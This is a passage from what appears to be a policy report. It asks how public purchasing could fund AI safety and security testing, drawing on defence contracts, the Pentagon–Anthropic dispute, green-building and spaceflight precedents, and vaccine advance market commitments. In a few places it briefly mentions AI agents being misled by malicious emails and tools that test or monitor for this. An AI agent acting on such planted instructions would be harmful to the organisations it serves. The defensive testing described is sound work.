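American defence law comes closer to creating demand for the protection of model weights. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to write it into contractors' obligations. The framework must address insider threats, supply chain risks, tampering, and the theft or exposure of AI systems and data. A developer might buy secure hardware, access controls or attack testing to meet demanding contract terms, but it could satisfy a weak framework with its existing cybersecurity.

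A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model contract clauses for AI, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The high-risk version follows the EU's AI Act and requires suppliers to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight, and make systems accurate, robust and secure. The clauses are based on terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote for its suppliers.

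Using the clauses is voluntary, so a town council can leave them out of its contract. But they let hundreds of small buyers without AI specialists ask for similar evidence. A company selling software to schools could then pay for one set of tests and use the results in many bids.

### What Britain's £100 million scheme buys

The UK launched its Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme on 31 August 2026, with up to £100 million to spend over its lifetime. It is open to UK-registered start-ups and small and medium-sized companies building AI capabilities in the country. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) says contracts will range from £250,000 to £10 million, with most around £1 million to £3 million. Companies keep their intellectual property and don't need a minimum turnover or cash reserve, and some can get money upfront.

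The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes the first four competitions, one of which is for buying safety and security products.

| Competition | Public partner | What companies would develop | Does it buy AI safety or security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS productivity | Department of Health and Social Care | Systems that automate work and coordinate care | No |
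| Defence | Ministry of Defence | AI that works securely across military systems and in the field | Only as a feature of other products |
| Computing efficiency | The business and science department, with the research agency ARIA | Hardware and software that get more work out of public computers | No |
| Safe AI agents | National Cyber Security Centre | Ways to assess and reduce the risks of particular agents | Yes |

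The fourth competition is aimed at the people who run security in large organisations. A hospital's security chief, for example, might have to decide whether to let an AI agent reschedule appointments. A winning company could build a tool that checks which patient records the agent can open, what happens if a malicious email misleads it, and how the hospital would cope if the agent stopped working. According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, companies can also propose monitoring, controls or safer system designs.

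The government has not said how much each competition will get. An equal split would give the agent competition £25 million, enough for about 12 contracts of £2 million each. Its share could well be smaller because further competitions are due to follow. For comparison, £25 million is about 2.5% of what DSIT estimates British AI assurance firms add to the economy in a year.

That could be very helpful for a dozen start-ups, but the scheme pays only for research and development before a product goes on general sale. The health service or private companies would still have to buy the hospital tool. The competition also gives preference to solutions that can spread widely, such as those built on open-source frameworks. This is good for users but may make it harder for a company to charge for the result. The competition is not designed to protect the weights of frontier models or test those models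 for dangerous capabilities.

### How much leverage a contract gives

A profit-seeking company will comply with a government's safety conditions when

mG + D > C

where G is its annual sales to the government, m is the share of those sales left after running costs, D is the extra profit that compliance brings from other customers, and C is the annual cost of compliance.

In July 2025, for example, Anthropic announced a two-year Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million, or at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 it said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the agreement made up at most about 0.7% of sales. If half of the $100 million was left after running costs, the company had $50 million a year at stake.

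This profit is more than enough to make Anthropic buy an audit costing $5 million a year, but too little to pay for security against state-backed thieves if that costs, say, $200 million a year. To cover that, the company would need another $150 million in profit from other customers, which at the same margin means $300 million in extra sales, or about 2% of its February revenue. In April, Anthropic put its revenue at over $30 billion a year, which reduces the agreement's share of revenue to about a third of 1%. So even when a government contract is large, the reaction of private customers can matter more than the contract.

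Nominal prices can weaken this leverage, as they do in the GSA's OneGov programme, which negotiates discounts for the whole federal government. Anthropic offered Claude to agencies at $1 per user until the end of October 2026, and Google offered Gemini at $0.47 per agency until 15 November, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Anthropic would have received $2 million if two million federal employees had used Claude, and Google would have received $188 if 400 agencies had taken Gemini. At such prices, m is almost certainly negative, and a company that gave up the contract rather than accept a safety condition would save money in the short run. The government could still threaten the company's later sales or its reputation, and sellers may accept early losses because they expect agencies to come to depend on their products.

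Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved to charging by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes. Anthropic's new deal gives federal agencies 40% off. OpenAI's gives federal, state, local and tribal governments 50% off until the end of 2028, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). If tokens with a list price of $100 cost $50 to supply, a 40% discount cuts the seller's profit from $50 to $10, and a 50% discount removes it. Neither deal requires a minimum purchase, so the sellers have no guaranteed sales.

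Taxpayers gain from low prices. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) reported the programme's savings in August, and the OpenAI deal includes the GSA's AI terms. But the GSA has limited bargaining power, and it could have used some of it to seek tougher safety conditions instead of discounts. Nominal prices can also undermine a scored competition. If one company offered the health agency its chatbot for $1, the price formula would give a $10 million rival almost none of the 30 points for price, and the 10 points for safety could not make up the difference.

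### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also use its purchasing power to press a seller to drop safety restrictions. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused the day before the deadline.

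Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Civilian agencies were also ordered to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

The department argues that it shouldn't have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (summarised in Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). An officer using Claude to sort intelligence during an attack, for example, can't stop to ask whether the seller would call the task surveillance. Supporters of the department can add that voters and courts hold the government to account for its use of force, whereas a software company answers mainly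 to its owners.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons. He also warned that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of a person's life. An agency might obtain every record lawfully, so a contract that allowed any lawful use would offer little protection against this. Anthropic has argued in court that upholding the exclusion puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

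Courts have disagreed over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes. Another ruling went against the Pentagon in August (Deutscher 2026, *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models*). But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November Morse thought it probably would (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

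The department has a strong case for buying from someone else if it dislikes a seller's terms, but its case for the supply chain label is harder to assess. Ending its own contract would not have removed Claude from contractors' work on the department's systems, which also concerned the court. But the label can harm a company far more than losing one customer would. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

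Suppose contractors accounted for 5% of Anthropic's February revenue and all of them left. The company would lose $700 million in annual sales and, at the margin used above, $350 million in profit, seven times what it had at stake in the original agreement. Anthropic kept its restrictions anyway, so either it expected smaller losses or it valued the restrictions for other reasons. A start-up that earned half its revenue from defence could hardly afford to do the same. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising such disputes.

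For a time, the same pressure looked likely to spread to civilian purchasing. The GSA's March draft of its AI clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for "any lawful" purpose and barred the systems from refusing requests because of the seller's discretionary policies, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The June draft dropped both provisions (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). By late October, the GSA was offering agencies a new discount on Claude, while the Pentagon was still in court defending its decision to exclude it.

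Terms like those in the March draft would reduce demand for some safety products more than others. A seller that can't limit how the government uses its model has less reason to buy tools for detecting forbidden uses. The military still needs models that are reliable and protected against theft, so demand for reliability tests and for securing model weights could continue.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests requiring the executive branch to get specific approval from Congress before using AI in sensitive areas, which might include criminal investigations and domestic intelligence. Its application would describe the safeguards and include test results. Legislation would then set the restrictions instead of a company's contract, and officials would have a reason to pay for testing that would convince a sceptical legislator. However, Congress would have to judge complicated technical proposals,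 and could be slow or partisan.

### What changes of government do to demand

Safety suppliers have to invest before they earn anything, so they care how long a purchasing rule will last. In April 2025, the budget office issued two memoranda that rescinded and replaced the previous administration's AI memoranda (Department of Energy, 2026). The earlier memorandum on buying AI, issued in September 2024, had lasted just over six months. Vought's memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

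Suppose a company is considering building a $6 million laboratory to test AI systems sold to the government. The laboratory would last five years and bring in $2 million a year after running costs for as long as agencies required the tests. If the company is sure the requirement will last, it expects $10 million and builds the laboratory. If it sees a 30% chance of the requirement ending after each year, its expected income falls to about $5.5 million, which is less than the laboratory would cost, so it doesn't build. The government may therefore get too few testers even if it intends to keep the requirement, because companies doubt that it will last.

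A new government can also change how the rules define safety. A company that built tests for unfair treatment of benefit claimants might have to adapt them to measure political neutrality. The skills overlap, but much of the test material would need replacing. Rules can change substantially even without an election. The GSA produced three substantially different versions of its AI clause between March and September 2026, all under the same president. The final version departs from the agency's normal regulations, and the GSA can withdraw it or put it through formal rulemaking.

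Requirements in legislation are usually harder to remove than those in memoranda, which favours the security framework in defence law. Demand should also last longer for products that several kinds of customer want. A tester that sells to federal agencies, state governments and banks can stay in business if one of the rules that creates demand for its work is repealed. Long contracts help less if they don't commit anyone to buy. OpenAI's OneGov deal runs beyond the next presidential election, but it has no minimum order, so an agency could stop using ChatGPT the day after the election and owe nothing more.

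## What earlier public purchasing did to wider markets

Safety suppliers are less exposed to changes in government rules if public buying also brings in private customers. Government orders can do this by attracting suppliers and settling which standard everyone uses, but in theory they could also drive private customers away by pushing up prices or persuading them that the state is already doing enough. AI purchasing rules are too new to show which effect is stronger, so the evidence here comes from green buildings, defence research, spaceflight and cybersecurity.

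### Green public buildings in California

Between 2001 and 2008, dozens of Californian cities adopted green building policies, most of which required new public buildings to meet the LEED standard. LEED, run by the non-profit US Green Building Council, awards points for features such as bike racks and cleaned-up industrial land. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) examined whether private developers also adopted LEED where the rules didn't apply to them. They matched 26 cities that had such a policy with 180 that didn't, using population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment.

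Private developers registered about 2.1 more buildings for certification for each year a city's policy had been in place, roughly 30% of the average city's total for the whole period. The cities registered about 0.56 more public buildings a year, so there were nearly four extra private buildings for every extra public one. The policies were also associated with 9.2 more accredited professionals a year (architects, engineers and others who have passed an exam on the standard), a rise of 22%. The result for professionals is weaker, because a difference that large would appear by chance up to one time in ten if the policies had no effect.

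Cities that bordered a city with a policy also had 12% more private registrations and 10% more accreditations than their own matched controls. This helps rule out one alternative explanation, that councils with green policies were also giving green developers quicker permits.

The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel compare the same cities before and after the policies began. Registrations and accreditations grew faster afterwards in the cities with policies, but not by enough to rule out chance. The changes in neighbouring cities were statistically significant, but professionals there were already getting accredited at a faster rate before the policies began. Some spillover seems likely, but 30% is a shaky estimate of its size.

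The policies probably worked by bringing in new suppliers. Their effect was no larger in greener cities, where we would expect a larger one if they had worked by making people aware of LEED. Nor was it smaller in large cities, which already had plenty of competition, so making existing suppliers cheaper should have had less effect there. Simcoe and Toffel think developers were waiting for architects who knew the standard, while architects were waiting for developers who wanted it.

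AI testing could have a similar problem. Suppose a testing firm would spend $600,000 a year on staff and equipment and earn $50,000 per audit before those costs. It would need to sell 12 audits a year to break even. If only ten software companies would buy one each year, nobody opens the firm. If a government then requires audits each year for four systems it is buying, the firm can sell 14 and opens, and the ten companies can buy audits that weren't available before.

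Green building had advantages that AI safety lacks. Certified buildings rented for 3% to 5% more, so developers had their own reason to pay for certification. Government accounted for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, whereas Anthropic's Pentagon agreement made up less than 1% of the company's sales. An assessor can score a building once, when it is finished, but AI systems keep changing, so a private buyer has to keep paying for new tests. That gives testers a steadier income, but it makes the decision harder for each buyer than for a developer spending about $30,000 on the extra design and paperwork for a typical LEED building.

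Even for buildings, Simcoe and Toffel measured the spread of certificates, not the energy saved. They also warn that a government can lock a market into whichever standard it chooses, and that suppliers may aim just above a sharp pass mark.

### Open and conventional contests in the US Air Force

The US Air Force gives small companies research contracts through the federal Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. The Air Force traditionally described in detail what it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added "open" contests, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

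*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. In each contest, evaluators score the proposals and the Air Force funds those above a cut-off that depends on its budget. Companies just above and just below the cut-off should be much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

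Winning an open contest raised a company's chance of getting a defence contract outside the SBIR programme by 11.4 percentage points, of receiving venture capital investment by about 12 points, and of getting a patent by 8.9 points. A conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, although it was worth $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for an open award. Conventional awards did seem to make companies more likely to win further SBIR awards. Apparently, the Air Force was supporting some companies that were good at winning research contracts but seldom sold it anything else.

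In open contests, 9.7% of applicants already had venture capital, compared with 2.3% in conventional contests. This difference in applicants might explain the results, so Howell and colleagues also looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional contest and later to an open one. Among these, an open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by 15.1 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was no longer distinguishable from zero, so part of the venture capital result may depend on who applied. Among conventional contests, those with looser descriptions produced more patents than tightly specified ones.

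Such a small award probably matters because a start-up can use it to show investors that a very large customer is interested, and because larger contracts may follow. The best-known winner, the weapons company Anduril, received its first award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in defence contracts by 2023. The estimates have wide margins of error, and one of the four researchers worked for the Air Force, but the comparison is the most rigorous discussed here.

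For AI safety, it suggests that a government should describe the problem and leave the solution open while products are still being invented. A hospital regulator might ask for ways to stop AI agents from acting on malicious emails, rather than a particular kind of filter. Britain's competition for safe AI agents leaves companies some of this freedom. The Air Force can find out whether a new drone part is useful by using it, but a hospital could use a bad filter for a year without noticing if no serious attack came. So the government would still need a demanding test before buying in quantity, and it could write a better one after seeing what the companies had built.

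### NASA's commercial cargo programme

In 2006, NASA began paying companies to develop spacecraft that could carry supplies to the International Space Station after the Space Shuttle retired. It set out what it needed, left the design to the companies and paid them a fixed amount for each milestone they completed. SpaceX finished all 40 of its milestones by August 2012 for $396 million (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, 2013, *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned*).

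The programme had two suppliers at a time. NASA dropped one of the first pair, Rocketplane Kistler, in 2007 when the company couldn't raise enough private money, and replaced it with Orbital Sciences. NASA's history of the programme, *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), puts the agency's total spending at $788 million and the companies' at about $1 billion. The companies had good reason to invest, because in December 2008, well before either had reached the station, NASA awarded SpaceX $1.6 billion for 12 delivery flights and Orbital $1.9 billion for eight.

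NASA bore some of the risk in its commercial cargo program. In May 2011 the House Science Committee (2011) complained that the agency had spent over $1.25 billion on commercial cargo without a demonstration flight to the International Space Station, and that it had asked for 62% more development money than first planned. SpaceX made its first delivery a year later. Each supplier later lost a cargo rocket, Orbital in 2014 and SpaceX in 2015, which showed the value of having two suppliers.

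SpaceX spent about $390 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket, including $90 million for an earlier rocket, according to Zapata in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*. Supporters often say that NASA would have spent ten times as much, but the comparison depends on which estimate one uses from NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011).

| NASA's estimate for developing Falcon 9 | Cost | Multiple of the actual cost |
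|---|---|---|
| First estimate, NASA's traditional approach | $3,977 million | 10.2 |
| First estimate, more commercial approach | $1,695 million | 4.3 |
| Revised estimate, contract that reimburses costs and adds a fee | $1,383 million | 3.5 |
| Revised estimate, fixed-price contract | $443 million | 1.1 |

NASA revised its figures after its staff visited SpaceX and learned, among other things, that the rocket reused more existing hardware than they had assumed. The fixed-price estimate also leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for overruns. Removing those items from the other revised estimate lowers it to about $900 million, roughly twice the fixed-price one. So the programme was probably a bargain, but "ten times cheaper" overstates how much the method of purchase saved.

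Demand spread beyond NASA for the rockets, but hardly at all for the cargo spacecraft. Hackler reports that in 2014 NASA was still the only customer for deliveries to orbit, though both companies had sold launches to others. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) reports that by 2018 SpaceX was advertising launches at $2,720 per kilogram, a twentieth of the Shuttle's cost, and that rivals were cutting their costs too. Satellite operators had already wanted cheaper launches. But the programme has no control group, so nobody can say how much of this SpaceX would have achieved without NASA.

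### FedRAMP and CMMC

The two security regimes are closer to AI safety in subject, but the evidence on them is weaker. FedRAMP lets a cloud company have its security assessed once and reuse the approval with many federal agencies. In January 2024, the Government Accountability Office reported that pursuing approval cost anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Under the traditional route, a company also needed a federal agency to sponsor it, which was hard for a start-up with no federal customers.

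The long wait for FedRAMP approval was partly administrative. In the summer of 2025, the General Services Administration said that FedRAMP had approved 114 services so far that fiscal year, more than twice the previous year's total, and had cut the wait for final review from over a year to about five weeks. A year would be too long to wait for approval of AI models, which change quickly.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that handle sensitive information for the US Defense Department. At its middle level, most companies need an outside assessment every three years against 110 security requirements. In its final rule of October 2024, the department expected about 76,600 companies to need one, at a cost of around $105,000 over the three years for a small company. That figure excludes the cost of the security itself, which contracts already required.

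When fully phased in, the rule would require about 25,500 assessments a year. Fewer than 100 firms were approved to carry them out in late 2025, so each would have to do more than 250 a year. The government contributed to the shortage by announcing the scheme in 2019, redesigning it in 2021 and only starting to put it into contracts in November 2025, which gave assessors little reason to hire early. A compulsory AI audit could face a similar shortage, with developers waiting for a few testers or accepting rushed audits.

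CMMC reaches beyond the government's direct suppliers because contractors have to pass the requirement on to subcontractors that handle the same information. But their compliance is compulsory, so we can infer little from it about whether a company with no defence work would pay for the same assessment. Nobody seems to have compared private demand with and without either regime, as Simcoe and Toffel did for green buildings. Some cloud companies run a separate, more tightly controlled version of their service for government, so their private customers may get none of the extra security.

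### When private buyers follow

Private customers most clearly followed the government in buying a product when they stood to gain from it, through higher rents or cheaper satellite launches. This suggests that private demand is most likely to grow for tests of AI agents for faults such as data leaks, because those faults cost the customer money. Demand for tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen will probably last only as long as a government or a law requires the tests.

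Private customers gain nothing if a developer builds a special version of its model for officials. Purchasing rules could deal with this by requiring evidence about the model that the developer sells to everyone, and by letting the developer show the results to other customers. Private customers can't benefit in this way from tests that rely on classified information.

Suppliers invested when they expected a larger sale to follow. The SpaceX and Orbital delivery contracts were worth more than four times what NASA spent on development, and an open Air Force award was a first step towards much bigger contracts. A secure chip enclosure may never have many buyers, just as the cargo spacecraft had only one, so its supplier would need a similar promise of later purchases. But some of its parts, such as seals that show tampering, might also sell to banks or to companies that store encryption keys,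 and the promise could then be smaller.

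## How an advance market commitment works

A promise of later purchases attracts investment only if suppliers believe it and the buyer can't push the price down after they have invested. An advance market commitment (AMC) deals with both problems by fixing the terms in a binding contract before anyone invests. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 to encourage the development of vaccines for poor countries, and most of the theory and evidence still concerns vaccines.

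### The parts of the contract

A sponsor, such as a government or a charity, pays a sum F into a fund and publishes a specification for the product it wants. The fund pays suppliers a subsidy s on top of the price of each unit they sell that meets the specification, until the money runs out. If F is $100 million and s is $5, the subsidy covers the first 20 million doses of a vaccine.

The buyer, such as a poor country's health ministry, pays a small share of the price. This copayment shows that the buyer wants the vaccine. In return for the subsidy, the supplier agrees to keep selling at or below a capped price after the fund is empty, so the country doesn't come to depend on a vaccine it can't afford later. A third party holds the money so that the sponsor can't withdraw it.

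### How a commitment solves hold-up

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) uses a bargaining model to explain why the buyer has to commit to terms before the supplier develops the vaccine. Suppose a vaccine costs $60 million to develop and is worth $100 million to its only buyer, after production costs. Developing it would create a net gain of $40 million. But once the vaccine exists, the $60 million is spent whether or not the two sides reach a deal, so they bargain over the whole $100 million. If they split it equally, the supplier gets $50 million and loses $10 million overall. Because the supplier foresees this loss, it doesn't develop the vaccine.

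The buyer would have been better off paying $70 million than going without the product. Saying beforehand that it would pay that much wouldn't help, because once the product was developed, the buyer would have reason to offer $50 million instead.

Now suppose the buyer, acting as its own sponsor, first locks $20 million in a fund that pays out only if the vaccine sells. This makes a deal worth $120 million to the two sides together. The supplier's half is $60 million, which just covers its costs. The buyer gets the other $60 million and has spent $20 million, so it is $40 million better off than with no vaccine.

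The supplier was only $10 million short, but the fund has to be twice that because the buyer can use the subsidy as a reason to demand a lower base price. In general, a supplier that gets a share β of the gains will invest if

β(V + F) ≥ R

where V is the value of the product and R the cost of developing it. A supplier that could get only 40% of the gains would need a fund of $50 million.

The buyer must not be able to take the $20 million back. If it could, it would count every dollar of subsidy as a cost, so a deal would be worth $100 million again and the supplier would expect the same $50 million as before. A contract that lets the supplier sue for the money can work as well as a locked account.

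### Why a fund may not add capacity

Sometimes a product already exists and the supplier only has to decide how large a factory to build. Hold-up affects this decision too, because the supplier pays the full cost of a larger factory but keeps only part of what the extra output is worth. It expands until

P(Q) = c + κ/β

where P(Q) is the value to the buyer of one more dose a year, c is the cost of making a dose and κ is the yearly cost of the capacity to make it. The two sides would gain most together if the supplier expanded until P(Q) = c + κ. With β at one half, the supplier behaves as if capacity cost twice as much as it does.

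Suppose the first dose each year is worth $10 to the buyer, and the value of each further dose falls steadily, reaching zero at 200 million. Making a dose costs $1, and the capacity to make it costs another $3. The best factory would produce 120 million doses a year, but a supplier that expects to get half the gains builds one that produces 60 million.

A sponsor might try to fix this with a $1.6 billion fund that earns 5% interest and pays $4 a dose. A factory making 60 million doses a year would draw $240 million a year for about 8.1 years, or $1.95 billion in total. One making 80 million would draw $320 million a year for about 5.8 years, or $1.84 billion. The larger factory collects sooner, but the money left in the fund earns interest in the meantime, so both sets of payments are worth exactly $1.6 billion at the start. In symbols,

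F = (sQ/r)(1 − e^(−rT))

where r is the interest rate and T the number of years the fund lasts. Raising Q shortens T and leaves F unchanged. The supplier therefore takes the subsidy and still builds for 60 million doses. Kremer and colleagues show that the same can happen with several competing suppliers.

The remedy is to give each supplier a share of the fund equal to the share of a target supply that it promises. If the target is 80 million doses a year, a supplier that promises 60 million can collect only three-quarters of the fund, or $1.2 billion. A supplier that promises the full 80 million can collect another $400 million, enough to make the larger factory worthwhile.

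A stricter contract pays nothing unless the supplier delivers a set quantity. The table applies the model's formulas to the example.

| Contract | Size of fund | Doses a year |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | None | 60 million |
| Fixed fund that keeps its interest | $1.6 billion | 60 million |
| Fund shared out by promised supply, with a target of 80 million | $1.6 billion | 80 million |
| Payment only for delivering 120 million | $1.8 billion | 120 million |

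The strict contract can cost less than sharing out a fund. Reaching 120 million doses with a fund would take $7.2 billion, because the subsidy would also apply to the 60 million doses that the supplier would have made anyway. But the sponsor has to know the supplier's costs fairly well to set the contract's quantity and payment. If it underestimates them, the supplier may turn the contract down.

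The price cap can increase capacity as well. Without one, a supplier with a small factory can charge more for each scarce dose. In the example, a cap of $4 and a suitable upfront payment would remove that advantage and lead the supplier to build for 120 million. The contract would also have to require delivery, since the supplier could otherwise threaten to stop supplying unless the sponsor dropped the cap.

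### Near and distant products

The capacity problem matters most for products that are close to sale. When a product still needs years of research, even the fixed fund can work, as in the $60 million example, because the supplier collects nothing unless it develops the product. The sponsor then mainly has to make the fund large enough. If the product is close to sale, the sponsor has to be careful about how the fund pays out.

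The maker of a near product usually knows its production costs and has no reason to reveal them, so a sponsor that wants to be sure of getting the product will probably overpay a low-cost supplier. With a distant product, neither side knows what production will cost. Kremer and colleagues find that this can make a distant product cheaper to sponsor than a near one, even though the sponsor must also pay for research. Researchers may still know much better than the sponsor whether an idea is likely to succeed.

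Products that are further from being developed are harder to specify. A loose specification may let a useless product qualify. If the sponsor keeps the right to reject any product it dislikes, it can use that right to force down the price, and the hold-up problem returns.

The copayment is meant to discourage suppliers from developing a worthless product that meets the specification. In the $60 million example, suppose the supplier could also meet the specification with a worthless vaccine that costs nothing to develop. The sponsor would know it was worthless, but the $20 million can only leave the fund through a sale, so the two sides could complete one and take $10 million each. The supplier only breaks even on the real vaccine, so it would choose the worthless one. A bigger fund wouldn't help, because each extra $1 million would add $500,000 to the supplier's return from either vaccine.

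If a health ministry has to pay even 20 cents a dose from its own budget, it will refuse the worthless vaccine. Without a sale there is no subsidy, so the $20 million fund is again a large enough incentive to develop the real one. The copayment also protects the sponsor if the need disappears, because nobody would pay for a malaria vaccine if genetic modification had already wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease.

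This safeguard works only if the buyer can recognise a useless product and is spending its own money. It can also deter buyers from a good product. In the pneumococcal vaccine programme described below, countries paid $0.20 a dose. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) calculate in *Advance Market Commitments* that abolishing the charge would have been worthwhile if it had increased vaccinations by about 5%, even if the money had very good alternative uses. India didn't join until 2017, and then in only five states. Full Indian participation might have enlarged the programme by 53%.

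### The $1.5 billion pneumococcal commitment

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Each year, pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, launched the commitment in 2009.

The target was a product close to market. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries had been on sale since 2000, and companies were running late-stage trials of vaccines for the strains found in poor countries. The early plan was for a fixed fund, but the sponsors accepted advice from a group of economists, including Kremer, Levin and Snyder, to tie the money to promised supply instead.

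Gavi's *How it works* describes the procedure. The World Bank held the donors' money, UNICEF invited offers and an independent committee decided which vaccines qualified. Each supplier had to promise a yearly quantity for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The target was 200 million doses a year, so a supplier that promised X million doses a year could receive X/200 of the fund.

In March 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year, which secured each company 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses. The companies therefore received $7 for each of those doses and $3.50 or less for each of the rest. Over ten years, the subsidy averaged 75 cents a dose.

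UNICEF held back part of the expected demand to attract new suppliers and get lower prices later. The Serum Institute of India joined in June 2020, in the commitment's final year. The table totals the agreements listed in Gavi's *1st supply agreements*.

| Supplier | Doses promised per year | Money from the fund | Lowest price per dose by June 2020, without subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 93 million | $697.5 million | $2.90 |
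| GSK | 72 million | $540 million | $3.05 |
| Serum Institute | 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

### What the commitment achieved

According to Kremer and colleagues, more than 150 million children have received the vaccines, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), an evaluation by an independent team, reports that supply rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017. GSK and Pfizer together invested about $500 million in production, though they had planned at least some of this before the commitment began.

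The figure of 700,000 lives counts all those saved by the vaccines, including some that would have been saved without the commitment. Gavi had already decided in 2006 to offer pneumococcal vaccines. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they "lack a valid counterfactual", since nobody knows when the vaccines would otherwise have arrived or what they would have cost.

The best comparison found for the pneumococcal AMC is the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. If pneumococcal coverage had grown at the rotavirus rate, 67 million fewer children would have received the vaccine, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

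The commitment explains at most part of the difference. The evaluation for Gavi found that a shortage of rotavirus vaccine led some countries to introduce the pneumococcal vaccine first. Most of the officials who made these decisions had never heard of the commitment, so it probably influenced them mainly by making more doses available. But the pneumococcal vaccine also spread faster than the vaccine against Hib, another cause of meningitis, so the rotavirus shortage is unlikely to explain everything.

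The commitment may have been good value even if it caused only a tenth of the difference from rotavirus. In that case, the $1.3 billion subsidy cost about $1,100 per year of healthy life gained. That is below $1,638, the average income per person in Gavi's countries in 2009, which the World Health Organization would have used as its threshold for "highly cost-effective" spending.

The commitment did less for research. Evaluators commissioned by Gavi found no evidence that it sped up the development of new vaccines, and the Serum Institute's vaccine arrived five years later than planned. It did encourage GSK and Pfizer to develop multi-dose vials, which lowered costs and helped them increase supply.

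The commitment also did not prevent shortages in the early years. According to *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF), supply fell up to 29 million doses short between 2012 and 2014, and 23 countries had to delay introducing the vaccine. MSF blames low early forecasts and companies that built only what their contracts required. Chen et al. (2024), in *Reevaluating the impact and cost effectiveness*, conclude that countries that introduced the vaccine late or reached few children suffered many deaths that the vaccine could have prevented.

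However, the evaluators found that over the whole decade, Gavi and UNICEF tended to overestimate demand and expect it too early. GSK and Pfizer had to pay to store unsold doses and stopped trusting the forecasts. The contracts guaranteed purchases of only 20%, 15% and 10% of the promised yearly quantity in the first three years, so the companies bore much of the risk that demand would fall short.

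### Whether the sponsors paid too much

MSF argues that the commitment mostly subsidised two large companies, Pfizer and GSK, for vaccines they had already developed. In a separate statement, MSF (2020) says both companies' vaccines were about to enter the market when the scheme began. The two companies received 82% of the money. They kept their production costs secret, so the people who set the price couldn't tell how much profit it allowed. Over ten years, the companies lowered their prices by only about 15%.

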